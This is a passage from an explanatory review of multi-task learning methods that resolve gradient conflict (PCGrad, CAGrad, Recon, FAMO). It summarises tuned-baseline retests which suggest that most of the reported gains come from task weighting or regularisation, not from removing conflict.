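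The PCGrad experiments seemed to support the method strongly. A reinforcement-learning algorithm learned all ten simulated robot tasks with PCGrad and fewer than half without it. Further experiments tested the changes in step length and direction separately. PCGrad's direction with the ordinary step length worked less well than full PCGrad, and its step length with the ordinary direction worked much less well. A longer step therefore doesn't explain the gain, but changing the direction also changes the weighting of the tasks, and this comparison does not separate those two effects.

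### Limited corrections and fewer shared layers

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) introduces CAGrad, which aims to keep the benefit of PCGrad while still minimizing the average loss. CAGrad searches a ball around the average gradient for the update that maximizes the smallest first-order improvement across tasks. The ball's radius is c times the length of the average gradient, so c = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent.

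CAGrad limits how far its update can depart from the average gradient to resolve a conflict. The limit is c times the length of the average gradient. For task gradients g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−3, 4), the average is (−1, 2), with a length of about 2.24. With c = 0.5, the limit is about 1.12 and the best update is (0.12, 2), which helps both tasks. With c = 0.4, the best update is (−0.11, 2), so task 1's loss still rises in a short step.

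Liu and colleagues proved that if c is below 1 and the step is small enough, CAGrad converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero. PCGrad has no such guarantee and can stop at many different compromises between the tasks, depending on where it starts.

These methods do not necessarily make conflict rarer. In *Recon*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) recorded the cosines between task gradients throughout training with PCGrad, CAGrad and two similar methods. The methods reduced the frequency of conflict only slightly, and in some cases increased it. They change how the network is updated when gradients conflict, but do not prevent conflict at later steps.

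Recon instead changes which weights the tasks share. It trains the network for a while and counts, for each shared layer, how often the gradients of two tasks have a cosine similarity below a chosen threshold. It then gives each task its own copy of the layers with the highest counts and trains the modified network from scratch.

On a dataset of images that combine a digit with an item of clothing, this raised the accuracy of ordinary joint training from 97.42% to 98.13% on one task and from 88.82% to 89.26% on the other. The model grew by only 1.4%, so the extra weights probably don't explain the gain. On 40 facial attributes, the average error fell from 8.33% to 8.22%, but the model grew by 57%, so some of the small gain could easily come from the extra weights. PCGrad without Recon was slightly worse than ordinary joint training on both datasets.

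Recon gives better evidence than gradient surgery that sharing particular layers is harmful and that gradient angles can help identify those layers. But separate layers also let each task learn its own features, which may help even if no single training step was harmful.

### Retests with a tuned baseline

In 2022, two groups asked whether these methods beat the summed loss when researchers tune both with equal care. Kurin and colleagues used the same code to compare PCGrad, several other specialised optimizers and the plain summed loss on overlapping digits, face attributes, street scenes and simulated robot tasks. They tuned regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from memorising its training data) and chose models on validation data before measuring them on test data. Several earlier papers had reported only validation results.

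No specialised optimizer consistently beat the summed loss. On the ten robot tasks, where PCGrad had looked strongest, the summed loss did about as well after Kurin and colleagues stabilised training with standard measures, such as a larger store of past experience and better scaling of rewards. On 50 robot tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher, and it took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the summed loss. On the 40 face attributes, each pass through the data took about 35 times as long with PCGrad as with the summed loss.

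Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods work partly as regularisers. When they trained on the face attributes without regularisation, the network overfitted early with the summed loss and later with the specialised methods. Adding a penalty on large weights to the summed loss delayed overfitting in a similar way, and stopping training early with the summed loss was enough to match the specialised methods. Training with the summed loss also quickly brought every task's training loss close to its lowest possible value, so conflict was not preventing the network from fitting any of the tasks.

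There are two proposed explanations for the regularising effect. Some methods, including PCGrad, can stop at points where the summed loss could still fall, and others have a random element that adds noise to training.

One of their comparisons tested GradDrop, another method meant to resolve conflict, which randomly drops parts of the task gradients where their signs disagree. A control version that dropped parts at random, regardless of sign, gave closely matching results on the face attributes. GradDrop's effect, at least, came from the noise rather than from resolving conflict.

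Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, looked at the trade-off between tasks instead of a single average score. They trained 54 small translation models from English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90% and trying six learning rates. The best of these models formed a curve of possible trade-offs. PCGrad and the other specialised methods produced results on that curve but never beyond it. In most runs, the weights these methods gave the tasks barely changed during training, so the methods behaved much like fixed weighting.

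The pattern was the same with German in place of Chinese. With Romanian, which had only 610,000 training examples to French's 41 million, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 beat every specialised method on both languages. The specialised methods ended up with nearly equal weights and did worse on new text. This counts against a general regularising effect, because regularisation should have helped most with Romanian, where data was scarce.

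Computing a separate gradient for each task also slowed the translation models from about 12 training steps per second to 5. With a similar amount of compute, Xin and colleagues could train a model four times as deep using ordinary weighted losses, and it was better at both languages.

Xin and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned baselines explain many of the published gains. When they simulated tuning the learning rate on a coarse grid of three values, the choice of grid changed the results 6 to 7 times as much as the random seed did. A gain that holds across several seeds can therefore still be due to a bad learning rate for the baseline. On the face-attribute benchmark, reported errors for PCGrad ranged from 8.69% to 10.01% across papers. But within each of the four papers they list with results for both methods, including their own, PCGrad and the weighted or summed loss differed by at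 most 0.16 percentage points.

Kurin and colleagues found that weighting the tasks equally was sufficient on street scenes. But Xin and colleagues found that most of the best trade-offs on those scenes gave the object-labelling task a weight below 0.2, because its loss is about ten times as large as the depth loss. Both groups agree that developers can usually get the benefits of removing conflict without doing so.

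### Where specialised methods win

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, suspected that the earlier tests were too easy. They compared the summed loss with 15 specialised variants on a problem that combined recognising one digit with redrawing another. They then tested the most promising methods on three tasks in street scenes, with 19 kinds of object to label, and on predicting 11 properties of molecules. They tuned every method's learning rate. The figures show average performance relative to separate networks for each task:

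| Problem | Summed loss | Best specialised method | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: recognise and redraw | −9.0% | −2.1% | −3.3% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | +0.6% | +0.1% |
| Molecules, 11 properties | −135.7% | −53.6% | −53.7% |

The specialised methods clearly beat the summed loss here, so the 2022 results do not hold for every problem, though they hold best for pairs of similar tasks. When Gama and Grassi had the network recognise both digits, or redraw both, the specialised methods settled on roughly equal weights and did no better than the summed loss. PCGrad, however, scored −8.2% on the mixed digit problem, hardly better than the summed loss, and Gama and Grassi didn't test it on the harder problems.

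The column for fixed weights shows that most of the gain came from the final task weights. Gama and Grassi took the weights that a specialised method had given each task by the end of training and held them constant while training a new network. This recovered most or nearly all of the improvement, although nothing in the new run responded to conflict. Fixed weights were less reliable, however. On the molecules, weights taken from a run with a different learning rate gave results from about −50% to −95%.

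The FAMO method supports the same interpretation. It sets task weights using only the loss values, without comparing gradients, yet it scored −56.9% on the molecules, close to the best result.

Gama and Grassi connect the size of the benefit to gradient angles. They measured the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean of all the gradients. It was about 0.7 on the problems where minimizing the summed loss worked as well as removing conflict, 0.45 on the harder street scenes and 0.3 on the molecules. But this cosine, like the one Mueller and colleagues measured, falls as tasks are added even without conflict, from 0.71 for two perpendicular gradients of equal length to 0.58 for three and 0.30 for eleven. The 0.3 for the molecules is therefore what eleven unrelated tasks would produce. The value for the street scenes is lower than perpendicular gradients of equal length would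 give for that number of tasks, which could reflect real conflict or gradients of unequal length.

Unequal gradient lengths would also explain why reweighting helps so much. If one task's gradient is ten times as long as another's, the summed loss mostly trains the first task, whether their cosine is −0.1 or 0.1. A fixed weight corrects this imbalance at every step without changing the angle between the gradients.
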